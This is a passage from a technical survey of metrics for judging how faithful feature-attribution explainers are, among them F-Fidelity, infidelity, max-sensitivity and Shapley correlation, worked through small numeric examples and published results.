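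F-Fidelity still scores a fine-tuned copy rather than the original model. If the original is $g$, fine-tuning will sometimes hide $x_2$ while leaving $x_3$ visible, so the copy will learn to use $x_3$. C is then no longer exactly right for the copy.

One way to avoid this is to deploy the fine-tuned model itself. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, do this for text classifiers, extending the approach of Hase and colleagues to any amount of masking. During fine-tuning, half the examples in each batch stay intact and the other half lose a random share of their words, anywhere from none to all. A statistical test checks whether the masked texts used for scoring are out-of-distribution for the model. Because the deployed model can handle missing words, Madsen and colleagues can mask the words an explainer ranks highest and score the explainer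 without retraining the model.

They tested nine explainers on 16 datasets and found that explainers that mask words were generally more faithful than those based on gradients. The metric also removes words by masking them, which gives the masking explainers an advantage. This advantage is more legitimate than in most tests, because the model has been trained to handle masked words. As with the method of Hase and colleagues, the developer has to plan for the test before deployment.

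## Infidelity: predicting how the output changes under perturbation

Unlike ROAR and F-Fidelity, infidelity uses the original model. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, developed it from sensitivity-$n$. They treat an attribution as a set of predictions about how far the output will move when the input changes, and they measure the mean squared error of those predictions:

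$$\text{INFD}(a) = E_I\Big[\big(I \cdot a - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big].$$

The perturbation $I$ is a vector with one entry per feature, drawn from a distribution the user chooses. Subtracting it from $x$ gives the altered input, so $f(x) - f(x - I)$ is the actual drop in output. The dot product $I \cdot a = I_1 a_1 + \dots + I_d a_d$ is the drop the attribution $a$ predicts. Infidelity is the squared difference between the two drops, averaged over many draws, so lower is better and 0 is perfect.

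In the four-feature example, setting $x_2$ and $x_3$ to zero corresponds to $I = (0, 1, 1, 0)$. Attribution B predicts a drop of 4, which is correct. If we set only $x_2$ to zero, B predicts a drop of 2, but the output doesn't change, so the squared error is 4.

The dot product multiplies each attribution by the size of the change, so the attribution has to be a rate per unit of the feature, as the gradient is. Shapley values and occlusion scores already include the size of the change. Suppose a model values a house at €2,000 per square metre, and we reduce the area from 100 square metres to 0. A gradient of 2,000 correctly predicts a drop of €200,000, but a Shapley value of 200,000 would predict a drop of €20 million. Yeh and colleagues call attributions that already include the change global, and multiply them by 1 if the feature changed and 0 if it didn't. In the four-feature example every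 feature goes from 1 to 0, so the two versions agree.

### The choice of perturbation

Yeh and colleagues suggest several distributions for $I$:

- The difference between the input and a baseline, which changes every feature at once.
- The same difference for a subset of the features, with the others left alone.
- The difference from a noisy baseline, such as zero plus Gaussian noise.
- The difference from a baseline picked at random from several.
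- For images, the removal of a square patch of random position and size.

They propose square patches because neighbouring pixels are similar and an image has too many subsets of pixels to cover. In XAI-Bench, Liu and colleagues use a noisy version of the conditional expectation. They consider infidelity better suited than faithfulness correlation to models with strong feature interactions, because it changes several features together. They note that adding noise to one feature at a time would make the two metrics similar, so this advantage depends on the perturbation.

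### The attribution with the lowest infidelity

Finding the attribution with the lowest infidelity is a least-squares regression without a constant term. Write $\Delta(I)$ for the actual drop, $f(x) - f(x - I)$. Setting the derivative of the mean squared error to zero gives

$$E[I I^\top]\, a = E[I\, \Delta(I)],$$

and if the matrix on the left has an inverse, the best attribution is

$$a^* = \big(E[I I^\top]\big)^{-1} E[I\, \Delta(I)].$$

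Yeh and colleagues rewrite this using integrated gradients. Let $G(I)$ be the average gradient along the straight line from $x - I$ to $x$, which is integrated gradients without the final multiplication. Then $I \cdot G(I) = \Delta(I)$, and so

$$a^* = \big(E[I I^\top]\big)^{-1} E[I I^\top G(I)].$$

They compare this to applying SmoothGrad to integrated gradients, because it averages over random perturbations, weighting each by $I I^\top$. But these weights are matrices, so the result can lie outside the range of the values being averaged. For example, the gradient of $f$ with respect to $x_1$ is 3 everywhere, but one of the perturbations below gives $x_1$ an optimal attribution of 2.6.

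Several explainers are optimal for particular perturbations. If $I$ is always the full difference from the baseline, there is only one output change to predict. Infidelity is then zero whenever the attribution satisfies completeness, meaning that its entries add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. For $f$, the attribution $(8, 0, 0, 0)$ has the same infidelity as B. The matrix has no inverse in this case, since one equation can't determine four numbers.

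Adding a little noise to the baseline singles out one of the complete attributions. If the noise is independent across features and the model is smooth, the attribution that minimizes infidelity is approximately the complete one closest to the gradient at the baseline. For images with a black baseline, this attribution therefore depends on how the model responds to nearly black images, which are usually off-distribution.

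If $I$ changes one feature at a time by a tiny amount, the optimum approaches the gradient, if the gradient exists. The function $f$ has none at $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, because lowering $x_2$ slightly has no effect while raising it adds 4 per unit. If $I$ sets one feature at a time to zero, the optimum is the list of the resulting drops in output, which for $f$ is attribution A.

### Shapley values and the infinite weight

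Shapley values are optimal when the random subsets follow the Shapley kernel. This gives each subset of $k$ features the weight

$$\frac{d - 1}{\binom{d}{k}\, k\, (d - k)}.$$

With four features, each single feature and each triple has weight 1/4, and each pair has weight 1/8. The empty set and the full set have infinite weight because the denominator is zero. Yeh and colleagues present the probabilities as proportional to these weights, but this doesn't define a proper distribution because two of the weights are infinite.

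Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved the theorem behind this result, and they treat the infinite weights as exact constraints. The empty set has no effect on infidelity, since removing nothing changes neither the predicted nor the actual output. The full set requires completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Shapley values are therefore the best fit under the finite weights among attributions that satisfy completeness.

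If we drop the constraint on $f$ by leaving out the full set and using only the finite weights, the best attribution is $(2.54, 1.54, 1.54, 0.54)$, which adds up to 6.15 instead of 8. Requiring a sum of 8 raises every entry by 0.46 and gives $(3, 2, 2, 1)$, which is B. The constraint changes all the entries equally for any model, because the weights depend only on subset size, so leaving it out would not affect the ranking.

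Software can impose the constraint in different ways. Lundberg and Lee use the two constraints to eliminate two unknowns before fitting, while *FastSHAP* (2021) states completeness as a separate condition. *shapr* (2025) describes replacing the infinite weights with a large constant such as a million, which would give a sum for $f$ within two millionths of 8.

*Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) points out that weighting the subsets differently produces other recognisable sets of coefficients. The choice of perturbation therefore largely determines which explainer can score best. When Yeh and colleagues tested explainers with Shapley-weighted perturbations, SHAP had the lowest infidelity, as expected.

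### Infidelity of the three attributions

The table gives the infidelity of each attribution for $f$ under four perturbations. A random subset includes each feature with probability 1/2. In the last row, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are always removed or kept together, so every altered input occurs in the data.

| Features set to zero | A | B | C | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random feature | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
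| A random subset | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1.2 |
| All four | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A random subset, with $x_2$ and $x_3$ together | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A makes an error of 4 whenever we remove both $x_2$ and $x_3$. B makes an error of 2 whenever we remove exactly one of them, and C makes an error of 4 when we remove $x_2$ without $x_3$. A therefore has no error when we remove one feature at a time, but it has the largest error of the three when we remove all four.

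For random subsets, the optimal attribution is $(2.6, 1.6, 1.6, 0.6)$, with an infidelity of 1.2. No attribution can reach zero, because a sum of separate effects cannot reproduce the interaction between $x_2$ and $x_3$. B's infidelity of 2 therefore includes an unavoidable 1.2, and the optimal attribution would remove the other 0.8. The raw score doesn't separate these two parts, so a high infidelity may reflect a complicated model more than a poor explainer.

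The optimal attribution has lower infidelity than B but gives the wrong value for $x_1$, whose removal always lowers the output by exactly 3. The optimal attribution is B with 0.4 subtracted from every entry. The best linear prediction of the drop is B's prediction minus 1, but the formula for infidelity has no constant term, so the regression compensates by lowering every entry. If we gave $f$ a fifth input that it ignored, the optimal attribution would give that input a value of −0.33. The explainer with the lowest infidelity is therefore unsuitable for checking whether a model ignores a protected characteristic, such as an applicant's sex.

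Unlike ROAR, infidelity can distinguish $f$ from $g$. With random subsets, the infidelity scores on $g$ are 8 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, so C, which is exactly right for $g$, ranks first. This distinction depends on off-distribution inputs. If we remove $x_2$ and $x_3$ only together, the scores are the same for both models, and B and C tie at zero. Any other attribution with the correct values for $x_1$ and $x_4$ would also score zero if its entries for $x_2$ and $x_3$ sum to 4.

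*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example of how single-feature perturbations can mislead. The model has four features and outputs 20 when all are present. Removing each feature alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, so the attribution $(12, 3, 2, 1)$ has an infidelity of zero. But removing the last two features together lowers the output by 19, while the attribution predicts a drop of 3. The alternative attribution $(2, 1, 4, 3)$ has an infidelity of 28, but it ranks those two features highest and so does better on comprehensiveness, the drop from removing the top-ranked features.

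### Dependence on scale

Infidelity and the version of faithfulness correlation that removes several features can use the same subsets, predictions and outputs. Shanklin and colleagues put them in one category because both compare predicted changes with observed ones, but the metrics summarise that comparison differently. Halving B to $(1.5, 1, 1, 0.5)$ leaves all its correlations unchanged but raises its infidelity for random subsets from 2 to 3.125.

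Scale matters if people will read the numbers as amounts. An explanation that a missed payment cost an applicant 40 points is wrong if it cost 80, even if it is still the largest item on the list. But some explainers, such as guided backpropagation, don't claim to give amounts in the units of the output, and squared error penalises them for something they never tried to do. Yeh and colleagues therefore multiplied each attribution by the best possible constant before calculating infidelity in their experiments. The constant is

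$$\beta = \frac{E\big[(I \cdot a)\,\Delta(I)\big]}{E\big[(I \cdot a)^2\big]}.$$

With random subsets, rescaling gives A an infidelity of 3.38, B 1.22 and C 2.40, so C is now ahead of A instead of tied with it. Removing all four features no longer tests completeness, because doubling A gives it the right total and all three attributions score zero.

It also hides a more serious error. Because $\beta$ can be negative, $(-3, -2, -2, -1)$, which has every sign wrong, gets the same rescaled infidelity as B. A correlation would expose the mistake. Requiring $\beta$ to be nonnegative would prevent the rescaling from reversing signs while still ignoring scale.

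Software libraries differ on whether to rescale. Captum, a PyTorch library, offers $\beta$ as an option but leaves it off by default, according to its *Infidelity* documentation, whereas attribench's code multiplies by $\beta$ before squaring. The libraries also differ in their perturbations. Quantus lets users set the patch size and uses a black baseline by default, beexai adds noise with a user-set standard deviation, and Captum requires users to write their own perturbation function. The example in Captum's documentation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to inputs with a standard deviation of 1. For a smooth model, noise this small mainly tests whether an attribution matches the gradient, so someone who copied the example would measure something quite different from the effect of removing features.

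The number of perturbations can also affect the result. Captum draws ten by default, while Yeh and colleagues used 1,000. With ten random subsets of the features of $f$, there is about a 6% chance that none removes both $x_2$ and $x_3$, in which case A appears perfect. Readers need to know the perturbation, the number of samples and the treatment of scale to interpret an infidelity score.

### Results on images

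Yeh and colleagues compared explainers on three image datasets: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They replaced square patches of each image with a black baseline and averaged the scores over 50 images. The patches were up to 10 pixels wide on MNIST, up to 15 on CIFAR-10, and 10 to 30 on ImageNet. The table gives the infidelity of each global attribution after rescaling. "Optimal for squares" is the attribution they computed by minimising infidelity for these patches, using 20,000 random perturbations.

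| Explainer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.25 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 1.89 | 13.94 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 | 0.24 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 1.72 | 15.90 | 0.23 |
| Guided backpropagation | 2.38 | 15.99 | 0.15 |
| Guided backpropagation with SmoothGrad | 1.88 | 13.93 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 | – |
| Optimal for squares | 0.46 | 2.27 | 0.04 |

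SHAP has no ImageNet score because the version Yeh and colleagues used produced only noise on images of that size. The attribution in the last row was bound to do well, since they optimised it for the same metric and perturbations used to score it. Its lead shows only how much the other explainers could have improved on this test.

SHAP's result is more informative, because SHAP did much better than the gradient-based explainers without being optimised for square patches. However, SHAP does minimise infidelity for a different distribution of subsets, and removing a patch is more like removing a subset of pixels than making the tiny changes that the gradient describes.

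The CIFAR-10 scores also suggest that some explainers predicted almost none of the change in output. With rescaling, no attribution can have a higher infidelity than an attribution of all zeros, because $\beta$ can be set to zero. This ceiling is the mean squared change in output, which is 14.5 for $f$ with random subsets. Yeh and colleagues don't report the ceiling for their networks, but the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all scored within 0.04 of each other on CIFAR-10. These explainers usually produce different attributions, so the most likely reason is that all three were close to the ceiling. Reporting infidelity as a share of the ceiling would show this. It would also allow comparisons between datasets, which raw scores don't allow because doubling a model's output quadruples its infidelity.

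The same problem affects a comparison between two MNIST networks, one of them trained adversarially. For the gradient, infidelity was 2.42 on the standard network and 0.36 on the adversarially trained one. For SHAP, it was 1.20 and 0.14. Yeh and colleagues argue that adversarial training makes a network's gradients change more slowly, which makes a linear prediction more accurate. That is plausible, but the scores would also fall if the network's output varied less when patches were removed.

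### The study with 16 people

Yeh and colleagues also tested whether explanations with low infidelity help people understand a model. They made a dataset of images with a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. A network trained on images whose picture and caption always agreed learned to rely on the picture, while one trained after they replaced 60% of the pictures at random learned to rely on the caption. They confirmed this by testing each network on only one half of the image. The network that relied on pictures was right 90% of the time with the picture alone and 50% with the caption alone.

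Sixteen people then saw explanations of both networks from four explainers and had to say whether each network relied on the picture or the caption:

| Explainer | Infidelity | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Gradient with SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Optimal for halves | 0.00 | 0.88 |

This design avoids the main objection to human evaluation because people used the explanation to answer a question with a known answer, rather than judging whether it looked right. Their accuracy rose as infidelity fell, which Yeh and colleagues take as evidence that the metric is useful.

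The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Each person saw each explainer twice, so every accuracy is based on 32 answers. The first three accuracies correspond to 15, 16 and 17 correct answers, and guessing would give about 16. The apparent trend therefore depends on one explainer, with 28 correct answers. This explainer had an advantage because its perturbations removed either the left or the right half of the image, so it measured exactly the difference that people had to identify. It could also reach zero infidelity easily, because only the total for each half had to be right. The study does show that choosing perturbations to match a question can produce explanations that help people answer it. It can't show that infidelity predicts how useful ordinary explainers are, since people did only about as well as chance with the three ordinary ones.

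As a separate check, Yeh and colleagues replaced the last layer of a ResNet50 with random weights, which should change the explanations. All five explainers tested passed, with average rank correlations of 0.10 to 0.18 between the attributions before and after. When they ignored the signs of the attributions, the correlation was 0.28 for the attribution optimal for squares and 0.57 to 0.62 for the others. These results support the claim that low infidelity goes with dependence on the model, although an attribution can change with the model and still describe it badly.

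### Max-sensitivity and smoothing

Yeh and colleagues paired infidelity with a measure of how stable an explainer is. Max-sensitivity is the largest change in the attribution when the input moves by at most a small distance $r$:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|y - x\| \le r} \big\|a(y) - a(x)\big\|,$$

where $a(y)$ is the attribution for the input $y$. In practice they estimated it from 50 random points near $x$, after rescaling each attribution to have length 1. An earlier measure divides the change in the attribution by the distance moved, which can be infinite for a network whose gradient jumps. Max-sensitivity stays finite as long as the attributions do.

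An explainer that returned $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ for every input would have a max-sensitivity of zero, the best possible score, without using the model. A faithful explainer may have to be sensitive, because the gradient of $f$ can itself jump. If $x_2$ is barely larger than $x_3$, the gradient is $(3, 4, 0, 1)$, and a tiny change that makes $x_3$ larger than $x_2$ turns it into $(3, 0, 4, 1)$. On ImageNet, the attribution optimal for squares had the lowest infidelity in the table but also the highest max-sensitivity, at 1.33.

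Max-sensitivity is therefore more useful as a second check than as a target. Yeh and colleagues argue that moderate smoothing can improve both measures. Their example is a function of two variables that rises in steps, following $a$ on some stretches and $b$ on others. At $(20, 11.9)$ its gradient is $(1, 0)$, which makes $b$ look irrelevant, yet raising $b$ to 15.9 increases the output from 16 to 18. Averaging the gradient over a wide area gives about $(0.5, 0.5)$, which better describes the effect of larger changes. In their experiments, SmoothGrad generally lowered both infidelity and max-sensitivity, although a few scores were unchanged to two decimal places.

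They also proved an upper bound on the infidelity of a smoothed explainer:

$$\text{INFD}(\text{smoothed}) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \times \text{average INFD of the original nearby}.$$

$C_1$ is small when the model's response to a perturbation varies little between nearby inputs compared with the errors of the explainer's predictions, and $C_2$ is small when those errors tend to cancel out. If the fraction is below 1, smoothing is guaranteed to improve on the nearby average. The theorem allows $C_1$ to be as large as $1/\sqrt{2}$ (about 0.71), but the proof works only if $C_1$ is below 1/4. Otherwise the denominator is zero or negative, and the bound is meaningless because the quantity it bounds can't be negative.

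When Yeh and colleagues increased the smoothing radius from 0.1 to 2.0 on MNIST, infidelity fell at first and then gradually rose, while max-sensitivity kept falling. Choosing the radius by max-sensitivity alone would therefore favour too much smoothing.

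## Correlation with exact Shapley values

Shapley correlation compares an attribution with the exact Shapley values, which are taken as the correct answer, whereas infidelity compares an attribution's predictions with the model's outputs. Shapley correlation can therefore show whether an explainer approximates Shapley values well, but not whether Shapley values are the right description of a model, which researchers dispute.

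### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley introduced the value in 1953 as a way of dividing the proceeds of a joint project among the players who took part. Suppose $v(S)$ is what a group of players $S$ can earn together. In an explanation, the players are the features, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. With $F$ for the full set of $d$ features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

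$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

The last bracket is the marginal contribution of feature $i$, the change in output when $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The formula therefore averages the marginal contribution of $i$ over all orderings.

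For the model $f$ with a baseline of zero, adding $x_1$ always raises the output by 3 and adding $x_4$ always raises it by 1. Adding $x_2$ raises it by 4 if $x_3$ is absent and by 0 if $x_3$ is present. The sets that contain neither $x_2$ nor $x_3$ are the empty set, with weight 1/4, and $\{x_1\}$, $\{x_4\}$ and $\{x_1, x_4\}$, with weight 1/12 each. These weights add up to 1/2, so the Shapley value of $x_2$ is $4 \times 1/2 = 2$. The same calculation gives 2 for $x_3$, so the exact Shapley values are attribution B, $(3, 2, 2, 1)$.

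The main argument for Shapley values is that they are the only division that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to $v(F) - v(\emptyset)$, as in completeness.
- **Symmetry:** two features that contribute equally to every set get equal values.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never contributes anything gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if one game is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs.

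We can also derive B from the axioms alone. By additivity, we can treat $3x_1$, $4\max(x_2, x_3)$ and $x_4$ as three separate games. In the first and last, only one feature contributes, so that feature gets the full value. In the second, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are symmetric, so each gets 2 of the 4 points.

### Scoring an attribution

Liu and colleagues call the metric GT-Shapley, for ground truth. Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021), in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, use the name Shapley correlation and report a mean squared error next to it:

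$$\text{Pearson}(a, \phi) \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i - \phi_i)^2.$$

For $f$ with a zero baseline, the scores are:

| Attribution | Shapley correlation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 2 |
| B | 1.00 | 0 |
| C | 0.45 | 2 |

A and C have the same squared error because each is wrong by 2 on both $x_2$ and $x_3$. C has the lower correlation because its entries vary more than A's without following B any more closely.

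A's score of 0.58 is also B's faithfulness correlation, because both are the correlation between A and B, with the roles of attribution and target reversed. Faithfulness correlation compares attributions with the effect of removing each feature from the full input, while Shapley correlation compares them with each feature's average effect over all sets of other features. Liu and colleagues introduce Shapley correlation because their other correlation and ordering metrics test each feature against only one set of other features, which may be unreliable for highly nonlinear models.

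A perfect correlation doesn't guarantee that an attribution matches the exact Shapley values. The attribution with the lowest infidelity for random subsets, $(2.6, 1.6, 1.6, 0.6)$, is B with 0.4 subtracted from every entry. Its Shapley correlation is 1.00, but its squared error is 0.16. If all the exact values are equal, the correlation is undefined because a constant list has zero variance.

### The cost of exact values

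Computing exact Shapley values for $d$ features requires evaluating all $2^d$ subsets of those features, which means 2,048 subsets for 11 features and more than a billion for 30. Unless we use a single baseline, each subset also requires an average over the values of the missing features. If that average is conditional on the features present, real data rarely contain enough similar rows to estimate it.

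Liu and colleagues therefore generate their own data. If the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, the missing features are also normally distributed given the observed ones, and a formula gives their mean and covariance. For instance, if two features each have mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $\rho$, and one equals 1, the other has mean $\rho$ and variance $1 - \rho^2$. Liu and colleagues draw samples from this distribution and average the model's outputs. The distribution is exact, but for a nonlinear model the average still contains some sampling error. They acknowledge that synthetic data almost certainly differ from real data.

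Shapley values are faster to calculate for some models. In a linear model with weights $\beta_i$ and feature means $\mu_i$, the interventional Shapley value of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. The conditional version is much harder to calculate, even when the features are normally distributed. Chen and colleagues show that the part of the calculation that grows exponentially doesn't depend on the input, so we can do it once and reuse it for every prediction. Approximating that part for their gene-expression model with 1,000 samples still took six hours on a laptop.

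For decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm estimates the expectations from the share of training rows that reach each leaf. Scott Lundberg, one of its developers, told Sundararajan and Najmi that it implicitly assumes the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". TreeSHAP's values are therefore exact for that distribution, which may differ from the distribution of the data. Certain boolean circuits also have a fast exact algorithm. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) write in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that this algorithm makes it possible to check SHAP's estimates for these classifiers.

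### More than one exact answer

The axioms determine how to divide $v$ but leave the choice of $v$ open. Sundararajan and Najmi argue that the uniqueness theorem therefore gives no reason to choose one explainer over another, since researchers have used it to justify methods that give very different results. They distinguish three versions of Shapley values. Baseline Shapley replaces missing features with fixed values, while conditional expectations Shapley uses the conditional expectation. Random baseline Shapley averages baseline Shapley over many baselines drawn from the data, which amounts to using the interventional expectation.

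For $f$, the conditional and interventional versions both give $(1.5, 1, 1, 0.5)$. This is half of B, so the correlations don't change. But for $g$, which ignores $x_3$, the baseline version gives $(3, 4, 0, 1)$, the interventional version gives half of that, and the conditional version gives $(1.5, 1, 1, 0.5)$. The Shapley correlations on $g$ are therefore:

| Attribution | Baseline or interventional target | Conditional target |
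|---|---|---|
| A | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.45 | 1.00 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.45 |

C scores 1.00 or 0.45 on the same model and prediction, depending only on the target. Since C is exactly right for $g$, the baseline or interventional target is better for judging faithfulness to the model.

Sundararajan and Najmi found that the conditional version also credits unused features in practice. Their linear model of diabetes progression used only three of its ten features, but the other seven got non-zero values.

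Even the interventional version is ambiguous. When we remove both $x_2$ and $x_3$, we can draw their values together from the same row, as Kernel SHAP does, or separately, as Quantitative Input Influence does. In our data $x_2$ and $x_3$ are always equal, so at least one of them is 1 half the time when we draw them together and three-quarters of the time when we draw them separately. With separate draws, restoring either feature therefore makes less difference, and the Shapley values for $f$ become $(1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. A now scores 0.94, B 0.82 and C 0.37, so A overtakes B, although the model and the data are unchanged.

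The choice of reference data matters too. Geada and colleagues illustrate this with a model that adds its four inputs, evaluated at $(1, 2, 3, 4)$. With a reference of all zeros, the Shapley values are $(1, 2, 3, 4)$. With 100 reference rows drawn at random between 0 and 10, they are roughly $(-3.9, -3.2, -2.3, -0.9)$, negative because every input is below its reference average. The correlation between the two lists is 0.98, but the mean squared error is about 26, and ranking features by absolute value reverses their order. The squared error is therefore a fair test only if the explainer and the target use the same reference.

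Sundararajan and Najmi try to restore uniqueness by adding axioms. One requires that changing a feature's units not change its attribution. Another, demand monotonicity, requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature not lower its attribution. Under some technical conditions, Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies these and the original four. But if we replace demand monotonicity with proportionality, integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies the axioms. Proportionality requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero.

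Integrated gradients can therefore score badly on Shapley correlation without making a mistake by its own standards. Take the model $\min(x_1, x_2) + x_3$ at $(5, 1, 1)$ with a zero baseline. Integrated gradients returns $(0, 1, 1)$, because $x_2$ is the smaller of the first two inputs and so the one that limits the output. The exact Shapley values are $(0.5, 0.5, 1)$, and the correlation is 0.50. (Sundararajan and Najmi discuss the minimum on its own, but they give its Shapley values as 2.5 and −1.5. Those figures would be correct only if absent features dropped out of the minimum instead of being set to zero.)

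### The advantage for SHAP

An explainer designed to estimate Shapley values has an obvious advantage when exact Shapley values are the target. Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, tested several explainers on synthetic data from XAI-Bench. Their own explainer, IG², integrates gradients along a path that leads from the input towards an example of another class. Expected IG is a version of integrated gradients that takes its baselines from the data. Higher is better in every column:

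| Explainer | Shapley correlation | Faithfulness correlation | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.901 | 0.370 | 0.435 |
| IG² | 0.833 | 0.610 | 0.486 |
| Expected IG | 0.814 | 0.596 | 0.470 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.714 | 0.349 | 0.440 |
| Random | −0.060 | −0.033 | 0.458 |

Kernel SHAP had the highest Shapley correlation, which Zhuo and Ge call unsurprising. It was well behind IG² on faithfulness correlation and slightly below random attributions on monotonicity, although the monotonicity scores are too close together to mean much. The high Shapley correlation mainly shows that Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values, as it was designed to do, and isn't enough to establish that it was the most faithful explainer.

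Which estimator scores better depends on which Shapley values are the target. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point out that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, but Kernel SHAP estimates an interventional one. On $g$, a perfect run of Kernel SHAP would have a correlation of 1.00 with the interventional values but only 0.45 with the conditional ones. SHAPR estimates the conditional values, so it has the advantage when features are correlated and the target is conditional.

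The metric is most useful for comparing explainers designed to estimate the same version of the Shapley value, which is how Liu and colleagues recommend using it. It is harder to interpret for other explainers. For example, Geada and colleagues report that their version of LIME beat the official one in 14 of 18 comparisons on the two Shapley metrics. LIME isn't designed to estimate Shapley values, so this shows that the new version's output is closer to Shapley values, but not that it is a better implementation of LIME.

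How well SHAP approximates exact Shapley values also varies. The correlation was above 0.8 in the main XAI-Bench results, but Marques-Silva and Huang cite their own earlier experiments as suggesting little or none. They work with boolean classifiers, whereas XAI-Bench uses models such as neural networks and decision trees trained on simulated continuous data, so a good result on one kind of model may not carry over to another.

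### Objections to Shapley values as the correct answer

Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are generally unsuitable as a measure of feature importance. Their first objection is that both the conditional and the interventional expectation have serious drawbacks. They cite an attack by Slack and colleagues that exploits the interventional expectation's use of off-distribution inputs. The attackers built models that discriminated on realistic inputs but behaved fairly on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so the explanations looked fair. More accurate estimation wouldn't prevent this, since the exact interventional values use the artificial inputs too.

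Chen and colleagues reply that having two versions is not a critical flaw, because each is meaningful in the right setting. This is a good answer to the complaint that researchers can't agree on one definition, but the interventional version can still be manipulated, and Kumar and colleagues' other objections remain.

One of those objections is that conditional Shapley values depend on which features we list. Suppose a model returns $x_A x_B$, where both features are independent fair coins, and we explain the prediction at $(1, 1)$. The output is 1 and the average output is 1/4, so each feature gets 3/8. If we add a third feature, $x_C$, that always equals $x_B$, the model's predictions don't change, but $x_A$ now gets 5/12, while $x_B$ and $x_C$ get 1/6 each. $x_A$ now gets 2.5 times as much as $x_B$, and $x_B$ and $x_C$ together get less than $x_B$ got alone. Kumar and colleagues warn that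 if $x_B$ were a protected characteristic and $x_C$ a perfect proxy for it, two fairness audits of effectively the same model could reach different results.

Chen and colleagues saw this effect in real data. They trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health records for 25,535 people. They then added body mass index, which the model didn't use, to the list of features to explain. Under the conditional version, it received credit and the importance of the other features fell. They think this could help show whether a model relies indirectly on a characteristic its developers left out, but add that a simple analysis of correlations could also reveal this.

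Frye and colleagues proposed dropping the symmetry axiom when we know that one feature causes another. Their asymmetric Shapley values count only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If $x_3$ were known to be a copy of $x_2$, we would always add $x_2$ first, and the values for $f$ would be $(3, 4, 0, 1)$. This is attribution C, which had the lowest Shapley correlation of the three. Kumar and colleagues consider the need for prior causal knowledge a significant limitation.

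They also question the additivity axiom, which has little intuitive meaning for non-additive models. Suppose a model multiplies three independent features, each with a mean of zero, and the input is $(10, 1, 0.1)$. If any feature is missing, the expected output is zero, so the three features share the output of 1 equally. Yet a small change in the third feature would move the output 100 times as much as the same change in the first. Shapley correlation is undefined for every explainer on this prediction, because the exact values are all equal.

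A Shapley value can also mislead someone who wants to know what to change. Kumar and colleagues consider the model $2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. At $x = 1$ the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so $x$ gets a Shapley value of 2. Someone who sees this score might think that raising $x$ would help, but any change to $x$ would lower the output from its maximum.

Bilodeau and colleagues generalised this kind of failure in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (PNAS, 2024). They considered explainers that satisfy efficiency and additivity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. For models as flexible as neural networks, they proved that these explainers can do no better than random guessing on some questions about a model's behaviour, including how the output responds to small changes in a feature. The one-feature example shows why, since efficiency requires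 the attribution to equal the difference between the output and the reference output, whatever the slope of the model at $x$. The theorems also cover exact Shapley values, so an explainer with a perfect Shapley correlation could still fail on these questions.

### Irrelevant features with large values

Marques-Silva and Huang use a definition of relevance from logic to reject Shapley values altogether. Under this definition, a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. A set is minimal if dropping any feature from it would lose the guarantee.

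Their main example is a decision tree with four binary features. It outputs 1 when $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. At $(0, 0, 0, 0)$, the output is 0. Knowing that $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ are all 0 guarantees this output whatever the value of $x_1$, and no other minimal set does, so $x_1$ is irrelevant by their definition. But if we average over all 16 inputs, $x_1$ has the largest Shapley value in absolute terms, at 0.172, while the other three features get −0.120 each.

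One critique concludes that Shapley values are fundamentally flawed as explanations, and that any tool that approximates them is too. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the result to boolean functions with any number of variables. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) adds the case in which a relevant feature gets a value of zero, and proposes another measure of importance that respects relevance.

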